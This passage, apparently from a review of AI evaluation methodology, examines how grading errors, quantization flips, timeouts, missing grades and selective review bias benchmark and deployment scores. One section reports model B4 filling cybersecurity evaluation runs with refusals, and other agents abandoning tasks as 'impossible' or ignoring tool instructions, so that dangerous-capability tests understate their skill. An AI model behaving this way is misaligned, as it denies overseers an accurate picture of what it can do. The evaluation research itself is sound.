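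Acharya and colleagues' software assigned a score of zero when it could not read a grader's output. The average rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest grader's output was unreadable for 33% of the samples. Zeros can only lower a score, so these failures bias the results downward.

Acharya and colleagues also deliberately corrupted up to half of the scores in three-grader panels. One test inverted scores, so that on a scale from 0 to 4, a 4 became a 0 and a 3 became a 1. Inversion can leave an average unchanged. If a random 30% of scores are inverted, answers that deserve a 4 average 2.8, and answers that deserve a 0 average 1.2. If half of the answers deserve a 4 and half a 0, the overall average is still the correct 2. If three-quarters deserve a 4 and the rest a 0, the measured average is 2.4 instead of 3. They describe this kind of agreement between measured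 and true averages as "an empirical accident, not a property of the mean".

The researchers measured the error on each answer separately so that errors would not cancel in their results. They recommend replacing the panel's average with the *geometric median*, the set of scores with the smallest total distance from those the graders gave. In one test, they altered 30% of the scores by setting each quality at random to the top or bottom of the scale. The typical error per answer was about 1.45 points with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median.

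### Compressed models that change their answers

Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example by *quantization*, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. They usually check the result by comparing its accuracy with the original model's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) instead counted *flips*, answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which used 8-bit parameters, caused few flips.

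Both models' accuracy scores are correct, and flips are not grading mistakes. But if a team uses the original model's results to predict how the compressed model will do on particular questions, it will expect some wrong answers to be right and some right answers to be wrong, even though the overall score is still right.

The similarity between the gains and losses is surprising because a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro, this difference averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers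 and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it also becomes right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

Suppose the model originally answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and changes about 53 wrong answers. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain only 18 right answers, and its accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Accuracy would stay the same if 57% of them became right. This is plausible because Dutta and colleagues also report that including changes from one wrong answer to another adds 43% to the number of flips on MMLU. If gains and losses are equal, that means about 54% of the changed wrong answers become right.

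Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if the model will do work very similar to the benchmark. But they also tested compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scored. The models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, even though their benchmark accuracy was similar.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked for the same pattern on a larger scale, in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but answers had flipped in 128 of these, and the median flip rate across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a benchmark with 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right. A standard significance test for paired results correctly found no difference, because it measures only whether the changes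 favour one direction. The paper cautions that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in such a small benchmark.

A log that contains only totals cannot show flips. If both models answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, there may have been no flips or as many as 800, with 400 answers changing from right to wrong and 400 from wrong to right. Totals for each category would show only the net change in that category. To count flips, an analyst needs both models' results on each question. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses these results to calculate *correctness agreement*, the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both are 60% accurate and their correctness agreement is 53%, compression changed the answers to 7% of all questions from right to wrong and another 7% from wrong to right.

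Stored probabilities can also help estimate how often altering a model changes its token choices. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured how often the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) in each of 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models differed from the original model's. This rate was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 means that about 5% of token choices changed.

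Felicio's measure does not show whether any answer became right or wrong, but one result helps explain why compression has no strong bias in either direction. When the top two tokens were close, compression reduced the top token's lead in about 50.4% of cases and increased it in the rest.

Flip rates are averages too, and can hide differences between kinds of question. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) notes that researchers usually average flips over a whole benchmark and treat the result as a property of the compressed model. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a small model that chooses between named options. Storing its parameters in 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on tasks similar to its training data, but 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. Rerunning the original model with other batch sizes or a different row order changed none of 2,294 decisions,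 so chance variation between runs did not cause the difference. The gap may be smaller for other models, since Laya was close to guessing on the public questions and its guesses were probably easy to change.

Rewording a question has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions with the accuracy of a majority vote over several paraphrases. The vote corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, so the overall accuracy changed little. On the factual benchmarks SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, many answers varied even when accuracy was almost the same. Stronger models were more consistent on mathematics.

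### One broken component in a large test suite

When only one part of a system fails, the overall score can move very little even without an opposite error to offset the failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, tested this with an agent that takes food and drink orders for businesses. Their test suite has 238 cases, nearly all of which check a single component. They disabled or weakened one component at a time and reran the whole suite.

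| Fault | Cases for that component | Fall in its pass rate | Fall in overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejects out-of-scope requests | 11 | 36.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Ignores signs of the customer's intent | 20 | 25.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Never escalates a request | 16 | 50.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Security scan allows everything | 19 | 63.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Does not reformulate requests | 15 | 80.0 points | 5.9 points |
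| Does not divide requests into smaller goals | 11 | 90.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Does not match words to known items | 21 | 95.2 points | 26.5 points |

The first fault is a clear case of dilution. It made 4 of the component's 11 cases fail, but those 4 are only 1.7% of all 238 cases. Compensation was impossible in this experiment because all 238 cases passed beforehand, so a fault could only turn passes into failures. The last fault lowered the overall score much more because several other components rely on the one that matches words to items.

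Zhang and colleagues argue that people watching an overall score could dismiss a fall of 1.7 to 5.9 points as noise. That would not happen with this suite, because it makes no calls to a language model and gives the same result every time, so any fall from 100% is a real fault. The argument applies better to live evaluations. If an agent passes 80% of 238 live runs, the standard error is 2.6 points, and a fall of 1.7 points would be easy to miss.

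They repeated the experiment with Starbucks Singapore's menu and a suite of only 16 cases. The damaged components' pass rates fell by 50 to 100 points, and the overall rate fell by 6 to 38 points. Each component made up a larger share of the smaller suite, so the drop in its pass rate was less diluted in the overall rate.

A fault in a component with no test cases would not affect the overall score. Four of the 23 parts of the original suite had no cases, and the software reports these as uncovered instead of giving them a pass rate of 100%.

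Zhang and colleagues wrote each group of cases to test the component they later broke, so the large falls in the component scores are less impressive than they look. The damage also mostly stayed in one place, which is more informative. The broken component had the largest fall of the 19 tested parts in five of the seven experiments, and one of the three largest in the other two. However, the researchers chose these faults, and an unexpected fault might spread differently.

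### Deleting answers and hiding labels

Researchers can also create gaps in complete data and see how the results change. Qu and colleagues simulated answers from models to benchmark items, by default 1,000 of each, with a known ability for each model and a known difficulty for each item. They then deleted answers either at random or by outcome, as described earlier, and estimated the abilities and difficulties from the rest. They report that their method was robust to both the pattern and the amount of missing data, and that its accuracy was similar to or better than that of competing methods.

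This is more reassuring for rankings of models than for scores on individual items. An item whose wrong answers are all missing from the logs shows a 100% pass rate and no longer helps distinguish strong models from weak ones, but the other items still can.

A plain average over the remaining answers would be biased. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are right, spread evenly over the items, and a fifth of the items lose all their wrong answers. This leaves 500 right answers among 900, so the overall pass rate appears to be 55.6% instead of 50%. The pass rate for the affected items is 50 points too high. The error only raises pass rates, and it looks small overall because the affected items supply only 100 of the 900 remaining answers.

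In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid demographic labels instead of answers. A fairness audit compares a model's results across groups and recommends a method for reducing the gaps between them. Tomar ran audits on four prediction tasks based on US census survey data, including income and employment. Some runs hid race and sex labels at random, while others hid them more often for people outside the largest race-and-sex group. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods under test, so the evaluation could still use them to measure the results for every group.

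Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also used different samples of the data, so they overstate the effect of the seed alone.

Tomar also checked whether improvements by race or by sex hid worse results for combined groups, such as women of one race. When a method reduced a gap by race or by sex by at least 1 percentage point, 69.9% of the time either the corresponding gap between combined groups grew by at least 1 point or accuracy for the worst-off combined group fell by at least half a point. But the rate was 55.0% for pairs of runs that used the same unadjusted model, complete labels and different seeds, so much of the 69.9% could be ordinary variation.

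Nearly all of the excess came from one method, which sets a different decision threshold for each group to equalize their error rates. It produced a worse combined result in 94.2% of its apparent improvements. Without this method, the overall rate was 46.9%, below the baseline.

Tomar found that the threshold method reduced accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off combined group. This is *levelling down*, in which a gap shrinks because every group does worse, although the results look like gains for some combined groups offsetting losses for others. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72% in one group and from 80% to 70% in another, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, with no gain to offset either loss.

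An auditor would seldom recommend the threshold method, because only 1.7% of its improvements kept accuracy within 1 point of the unadjusted model's. In those cases, the combined result was worse 61.7% of the time, with a 95% interval of 53.5% to 70.1%, which includes the 55.0% baseline. When the method produced a worse combined result, the worst-off group changed 73.4% of the time, clearly above the baseline of 58.4% between reruns. An audit that reported only the lowest group accuracy would not show this change.

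### How common these patterns are

It is hard to tell from these experiments how often errors offset each other in practice, because the researchers controlled the conditions that produced the errors. Acharya and colleagues decided how many scores to corrupt, Zhang and colleagues decided which components to break, and Fiedler set the graders' error rates in the simulations.

Many of the experiments also introduce only one kind of fault at a time, so errors are less likely to offset each other. None combines two opposite faults, like the filter and the crashing script in the worked example. The nearest case is in Guerdan and colleagues' synthetic data, where two sampling biases offset each other by chance.

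*Certifying Compressed Language Models* comes closer to giving a frequency, because its 1,707 comparisons come from published results. But it covers offsetting changes between two models rather than offsetting errors in one model's score. Its count of exact ties also leaves out comparisons in which most of the changes cancelled but the totals still differed.

Tasks with known answers may not be typical either. They are usually easy to grade, so their grades are less likely to be missing or wrong than grades for open-ended work. To estimate how common offsetting errors are, researchers would need to sample real evaluation logs, regardless of whether anyone suspected a problem, and reliably regrade a random selection of runs in every category.

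## Re-analysis of published agent runs

When an organization publishes its evaluation logs, other researchers can regrade the runs and check the scores. These audits show whether the errors in a particular score offset each other or all push it in the same direction. They cannot show how common offsetting errors are, because the audited scores are not a random sample.

### An agent graded in half of its runs

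The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests many models on the same benchmarks and publishes the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. In one of these benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, such as a change to a flight reservation. HAL tested models on it with Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark, and with the Generalist, HAL's own general-purpose scaffold.

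In an audit from November 2026, Liu examined the nine models that HAL ran with both the Generalist and Tool-Calling scaffolds. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve looking up or changing something in the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower and trailed for eight of the nine models. But the grader had run on only 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's. The software had stored the ungraded runs as failures, so the gap alone doesn't show that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialized work.

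TAU-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. The agent can end it by calling certain tools, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, and the simulated customer can end it by replying with a stop signal. The Generalist does all its work, sends one closing message and exits. If it has not transferred the customer, TAU-bench grades the run only if the customer answers that message with the stop signal, which usually does not happen. Otherwise, the benchmark never compares the database with the correct result, and the run scores zero. Step limits were not the cause, since the ungraded runs had a median length of nine actions.

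Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the same version of the benchmark and graded them with the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent again. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the 13-point gap between the two agents became a tie.

| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded | Tool-Calling, all runs graded |
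|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | 24% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 37% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 32% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| o3 | 20% | 38% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 38% | 41% |

Storing ungraded runs as failures made the Generalist scaffold's published score 7 to 20 points too low for every model, so pooling the models did not cancel any of the error. The error did not cancel in the comparison between scaffolds either, because almost no Tool-Calling runs were missing grades.

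Liu's figures imply that about 59% of the Generalist's graded runs passed, compared with about 26% of its ungraded ones. Dropping the ungraded runs would therefore have made its score about 16 points too high, instead of 13 points too low. The worst-case bounds would have been 30% and 79%.

Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes a run on these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is more convincing because the agent's own tool calls include the required change in each of the 23 newly passing runs.

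Liu also tested the replay method on runs that HAL had already graded. Replaying the agent's own actions reproduced the recorded score in 97% of Tool-Calling's runs and 84% of the Generalist's. In almost all of the Generalist's mismatches, HAL's grader had passed a run that failed on replay, so the corrected figure of 43% is more likely to be too low than too high.

The scaffolds tie overall because differences in opposite directions average out. After the correction, the Generalist leads by 10 or 11 points with two models and trails with the other seven, mostly by 1 to 3 points. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist runs, so the smallest of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

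Anyone repeating this analysis has to remove the grader's actions from the logs first. The grader performs the correct actions to find the correct final state of the database, and the software adds them to the same list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, yet the log contained a complete correct solution. Liu's first count, in September, missed 73 graded runs because Liu looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Liu later posted a correction.

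Liu reported the problems to HAL on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced the missing grades, the grader's actions in the logs and a third error, which had doubled the reported cost of about half the runs that Liu checked. HAL added notes to the leaderboard. On the airline page, it now describes the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, and tells users to remove the grader's actions before analysing the logs. As of 3 November, HAL had not changed the scores or the archived logs.

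HAL had already withdrawn a third scaffold, Few-Shot, because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the benchmark. That leak would tend to raise Few-Shot's score, while the missing grades lowered the Generalist's. These errors would partly cancel in an average of the two scores but add up in a comparison between the scaffolds.

### Verdicts that changed in both directions

Liu also regraded runs from τ²-bench, a related customer-service benchmark. Its developers had revised the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks without changing the database or the airline's policy. Liu used the benchmark's own command to apply the new criteria to four older files containing 800 runs. The verdict changed for 77 runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped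 places in the ranking.

Suppose each file holds 200 runs by one model. The model whose score fell by 7 points lost 14 more passes than it gained, and the one whose score rose by 2.5 points gained 5 more than it lost. The other two models' score changes were in between, so the four models together had a net loss of at most 37 passes. At least 40 of the 77 changes must therefore have cancelled each other out. The combined score moved by less than 5 points, although nearly 10% of the verdicts changed.

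If the new criteria are correct, the old grades contained errors that offset each other. This is the clearest example in Liu's audit, but it involves only four files. Liu also treats regrading as a new measurement that can have its own errors.

One of those errors occurred on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The regrading command misidentified how the software had recorded four of the files, so it rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command reported them as ordinary results. On the banking tasks, regrading changed some failures to passes but no passes to failures. Gemini 3 Flash still moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth, because some models gained more than others.

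Buchanan and colleagues made a larger set of corrections to Terminal-Bench, repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, and tested agents on both versions. The average pass rate rose on 17 of the repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. One task's pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Another's fell from 53% to 37% because a broken build had left the old grader without the correct answer and it had accepted wrong ones.

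Across the 28 tasks, the rises add up to about 433 points and the falls to about 55, which gives a net change of 13.5 points per task and a gross change of 17.4. Most of the errors in version 2.0 lowered scores, so little of the error cancelled out. These figures also include some chance variation, because the agents attempted the tasks again. Some repairs changed the instructions as well as the grading.

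### Success within a limit and eventual success

A run that reaches a limit has a known outcome if the score measures success within the limit, but is censored if the score measures eventual success. Suppose 50 of 100 runs pass, 30 end with a wrong answer and 20 reach the limit before finishing.

| What the score measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success within the limit | 50/100 | 50% |
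| Success among finished runs | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Eventual success, worst-case bounds | 50/100 to 70/100 | 50% to 70% |

Dropping the 20 unfinished runs gives the correct eventual success rate only if those runs would have passed at the same rate as the finished ones. That is doubtful, because harder tasks tend to take longer.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually solve it with the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which uses each case for as long as researchers followed it. For evaluation logs, it estimates the share of runs still unfinished after a given number of steps. Each time d of the n runs still in progress finish at the same step, the analyst multiplies that share by 1 − d/n. A run that reaches its limit counts towards n only until then.

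Suppose the evaluators gave a random half of the 100 runs a limit of 50 steps and the other half a limit of 100:

| Steps | Runs in progress at the start | Passed | Wrong answer | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 51–100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the first 50 steps, 60 of the 100 runs finish, leaving 40% unfinished. The limit stops 20 of these 40 runs. The other 20 continue, and 10 of them pass. If the stopped runs would have passed at the same rate, the eventual success rate is 40% + 40% × 10/20 = 60%.

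The analyst has to count wrong answers as finished runs in this calculation. Treating them as cut-offs would mean assuming that those agents could still have succeeded, and the estimate would be at least 70%.

The method assumes that whether a run is stopped is unrelated to whether it would have passed. In the example, random assignment makes this assumption reasonable. If a monitor had instead stopped the 20 least promising runs, perhaps none of them would have passed. The true rate would then be 50%, and the estimate of 60% would be too high.

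If every run has the same time limit, Kaplan–Meier cannot estimate what would have happened after it, because no run continued past that point. Evaluators have to let some runs go longer. Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits on Terminal-Bench to as much as 32 times the original. Few runs then timed out, except with the small Qwen 3.5 models, and most of the remaining failures were runs that had finished without solving the task. With GPT 5.4 mini, the gap between two scaffolds shrank from 30 points to 5.

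Evaluators can save money by continuing only a random sample of the stopped runs. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) do this in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* to predict how many interactions an agent will need to complete a task. Their software chooses the runs at random, so it can use inverse-probability weighting. In the first example, if evaluators continued a random 10 of the 20 unfinished runs and 4 passed, each pass would count twice, giving an estimated eventual success rate of 58%.

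### Which stops are unrelated to the outcome

Raghu and colleagues (May 2026) assume that, for a given task, a fixed step limit is unrelated to when a run's outcome would be settled. They reject that assumption for stops caused by malformed output, because the agent produced the output itself and its mistakes are probably related to its chance of success.

They applied this distinction to 500 runs of Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online-shopping benchmark:

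| How the run ended | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished with a known outcome | 163 | 33% |
| Reached the step limit | 145 | 29% |
| Produced output that the software could not parse | 192 | 38% |

Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 runs with unreadable output and treated the 145 that reached the step limit as censored. The censored runs averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the finished runs, which suggests that the censored runs had harder tasks. An analysis of only the finished runs would probably have covered mainly the easier tasks.

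Their assumption is weaker than it may sound, because a fixed limit meets it automatically even when the finished runs are easier than the stopped ones. Excluding the unreadable runs also restricts the results to 62% of the original sample. It is reasonable to count malformed output as failure for an agent meant to work unaided. If it is counted that way, those 192 runs are known failures, and excluding them overstates the agent's performance.

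Counting censored runs as failures can also raise one score and lower another. Raghu and colleagues evaluated the model's confidence in its own success using a score that rewards accurate probabilities, where higher is better. When they added the censored runs, whose outcomes were unknown, and counted them all as failures, this rewarded low confidence and penalized high confidence. The score for the model's stated confidence improved from −0.82 to −0.66. The score for another measure, based on the probabilities of the words the model generated, fell by about 2.07 because that measure was usually above 50%.

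### Timeouts in published results

Terminal-Bench's grading software checks whatever an agent has left behind when time runs out. Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded passed. Some of those agents had presumably solved the task and were still checking their work.

A rule that counted every timeout as a failure would therefore lower some scores more than others. Timeouts cause 68% of failures under Claude Code and 18% under Gemini CLI. If 11.8% of timed-out runs pass under each scaffold, the rule would turn about 9 passes into failures for every 100 existing failures under Claude Code, and about 2 under Gemini CLI. Both scores would be too low, and the comparison between the scaffolds would also be wrong.

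Before analysing the failures, Buchanan and colleagues removed runs that ended in infrastructure errors, such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted model services. These made up about 27% of the original runs, a larger gap in the logs than the one left by timeouts. Some of these errors may have depended on the task. For example, several Terminal-Bench tasks used all of their allotted memory, so crashes caused by lack of memory would affect them more than other tasks.

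Timeouts have much less effect on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report that the share of runs reaching the five-hour limit ranged from about 1% under the lightest scaffolds to 5.7% under a scaffold called OpenClaw. The timed-out runs had lower scores, but they were only 3.8% of the total, which diluted their effect on the overall average. If they had scored as well as the others, the average would have been only about half a point higher.

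Unfinished runs matter more in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), where agents used specialist models, such as one that predicts how RNA folds, to complete four scientific tasks. A run received a score only if the agent submitted an answer before time ran out. Each task had 2,160 runs, and 19.3% of the 8,640 runs ended without a score. The share was 4.7% for astronomy questions, 10.7% for finding promoters (DNA regions that help switch genes on), 23.7% for estimating galaxy redshifts and 38.3% for RNA folding.

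On three of the tasks, the specialist model does better than a language model alone. Wiedmann and colleagues measure how much of the gap between them the agent closes. The last column below adds a calculation in which each unfinished run closes none of the gap:

| Task | Runs finished | Gap closed, finished runs | Gap closed, unfinished runs as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshifts | 76.3% | 75% | 57% |
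| DNA promoters | 89.3% | 84% | 75% |
| RNA folding | 61.7% | 85% | 53% |

Agents seem to do equally well on promoters and RNA folding when only finished runs are counted, but a user who needs an answer within the time limit would find them much less reliable on RNA folding.

Giving the small and medium models a longer time limit increased the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of finished runs. For the largest model, both figures rose. The average may have fallen for the smaller models because the longer limit added weak answers from runs that previously had no score. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that agents without enough ability or information use the extra time to continue an unproductive approach until they submit something. They found that the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every time limit, so the additional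 runs are probably not the whole explanation.

### How timeout rules could offset each other

These benchmarks treat unfinished runs differently. HAL's copy of TAU-bench stored ungraded runs as failures, Wiedmann and colleagues left unfinished runs out of the average, and Terminal-Bench grades the work completed so far. An overall score that combined several task types could therefore contain errors in opposite directions. The following example is inferred from these rules and is not a documented case.

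Suppose an evaluation is meant to measure eventual success on coding and browsing tasks, with 200 runs of each. In each category, 100 runs pass, 60 end with a wrong answer and 40 reach the time limit. The coding software drops the unfinished runs, and the browsing software records them as failures. With more time, 10 of the unfinished coding runs and 15 of the unfinished browsing runs would have passed.

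| Task type | Treatment of unfinished runs | Reported rate | True eventual rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Dropped | 62.5% | 55% | +7.5 points |
| Browsing | Stored as failures | 50% | 57.5% | −7.5 points |
| Average of the two | | 56.25% | 56.25% | 0 |

The average is exactly right, but the wrong category appears to be better. The errors cancel only because the score is meant to measure eventual success. If it were meant to measure success within the limit, the true rate would be 50% in both categories. The browsing score would be correct, the coding score would be 12.5 points too high, and nothing would offset that error.

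A similar problem could arise if an evaluation combined ordinary tasks and safety tests in a single rate of bad outcomes. Recording timeouts as failures would tend to overstate bad outcomes on the ordinary tasks, while recording them as harmless would tend to understate bad outcomes on the safety tests.

Different scoring rules can produce errors in the same direction. On Agents' Last Exam, some tasks give partial credit, while others give zero unless the output passes a basic check, such as whether a file opens. An unfinished run can therefore lose much more on one task than on another. Both rules usually give it a lower score than the agent would have earned with more time, so the errors add up.

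### Failures that were not real attempts

A run can also reach its limit without the agent seriously trying to complete the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 runs by nine anonymous models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made 10 attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, which required finding a hidden string of text called a flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

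About 30% of the runs by one model, called B4, contained roughly 800 messages each. In these runs, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, though the runs looked like long, unsuccessful attempts. B4 usually typed the refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 runs. The grader recorded the runs as failures because none contained the correct flag.

As with timeouts, how to interpret these failures depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Scoring the refusals as failures is correct if the aim is to measure whether B4 solves the tasks under these conditions, but the refusals provide almost no information about whether B4 has the necessary skill. The Institute concluded that the problem limited what it could claim about the model's abilities. In a test of dangerous skills, the error is in the less cautious direction because it makes the model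 look less capable.

The effect also depends on which tasks the model refused. The Institute counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 10 attempts. If each genuine attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten genuine attempts have about an 89% chance of solving the task. This falls only to 79% if the model refuses three of the ten, but if it refuses all ten, the task will count as unsolved. The review suggests that B4's refusals were concentrated in certain tasks. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 barely used the two main programming tools.

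Other models gave up partway through, claiming that a task was impossible or asking the user for help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the review, reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. These problems can also lower a pass rate even if the model has the skill. The reviewers also looked for very short runs, which might have indicated lucky guesses or a broken grader, and found none. They used a language model to label some of the messages and accepted its labels as accurate, so their figures for how often models gave up are approximate.

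In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) later used language models to search transcripts for four kinds of flaw. They confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, though the automated search did not find every flaw. Access to the answers and tasks that are easy to guess tend to raise scores, while broken tools and unclear answer formats tend to lower them. A benchmark with flaws of both kinds could have a nearly correct overall score and misleading results on individual tasks. To find out how much the errors cancel, researchers would have to correct the affected runs and record whether each score rose or fell.

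## Evidence from deployed systems

Liu and others could regrade old runs because benchmarks come with correct answers, which live systems lack. A company whose chatbot handles millions of conversations knows the true outcome only for the few that someone has reviewed, and reviewers often see only the ones that a grader has flagged. The mix of users and requests also keeps changing, which can stop errors in different categories from offsetting each other.

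### What reviewing flagged items leaves out

Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 conversations as violations of a company's rules, and reviewers check those 200:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | unknown | unknown | 9,800 |

The top row gives the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are real violations, which is 120/200 = 60%. The miss rate, the share of all violations that the grader fails to flag, also depends on the bottom row. At the same 60% precision, the grader misses 30 of 150 violations (20%) if the unflagged conversations contain 30, and 480 of 600 (80%) if they contain 480.

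The company also can't tell whether its overall rate is too high or too low. The grader flags 2% of conversations, which matches the true violation rate only if it misses exactly 80 violations, the same as its number of false alarms. The reported rate is too high if the grader misses fewer than 80 and too low if it misses more.

An analyst who used only the 200 reviewed conversations would find that the grader had flagged all 120 violations and all 80 harmless conversations, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Medical researchers call this distortion *verification bias*, which occurs when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about cancer in the others. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, examining only patients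 with a positive result makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983.

The correction requires reviewing some unflagged conversations. If reviewers check a random 490 of the 9,800 and find 2 violations, the estimated number of misses is 40 and the estimated sensitivity is 120/160 = 75%. Because this estimate relies on only 2 violations, its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 96%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* identifies this weakness when there are few false negatives. Precision can also be wrong if reviewers choose cases partly for reasons other than the flag, such as user complaints. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision is unbiased when the decision to check a case depends only on the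 test result.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, evaluated Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They used a model grader to search 20,000 real conversations for mentions of suicide or self-harm. It flagged 800, and Ash's own safety classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found three in which a user who mentioned self-harm received no crisis resources. The reported failure rate of 3/800, or 0.38%, does not cover the 19,200 conversations that the grader did not flag.

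Clinicians then reviewed a random 600 of the 20,000 without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| | Suicide or self-harm content | No such content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 589 | 589 |

The grader flagged 1.8% of these conversations, but the true share was 1.0%. It made five false alarms and missed no true cases, so no misses offset the false alarms. With only six true cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

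Ash provided crisis resources in all six cases. Finding no failures in 600 conversations puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, or about 100 failures in the full 20,000. Stamatis and colleagues also divide the three known failures by the grader's sensitivity, which gives a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures. This assumes the grader detects failures as reliably as it detects other mentions of self-harm. Conversations that Ash handles badly may also be harder to grade. For example, one user wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours that the safety classifier did not recognize.

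Errors partly cancelled in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026). A language model labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or non-toxic, and a second program flagged labels that were probably wrong. Reviewers then checked 5,000 of the 122,883 unflagged conversations. Of the 200 that the model had labelled toxic, 7 were not, and of the 4,800 that it had labelled non-toxic, 4 were toxic. The study estimates an error rate of 0.105% for all unflagged conversations, which implies about 100 missed toxic conversations and 27 false alarms. The false alarms would offset about a quarter of the misses, so a count of toxic conversations in this group based on the model's labels would be about 75 too low. Because the reviewers found only four misses, the true number of misses could plausibly range from 30 to 260.

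### Measuring how often users see violations

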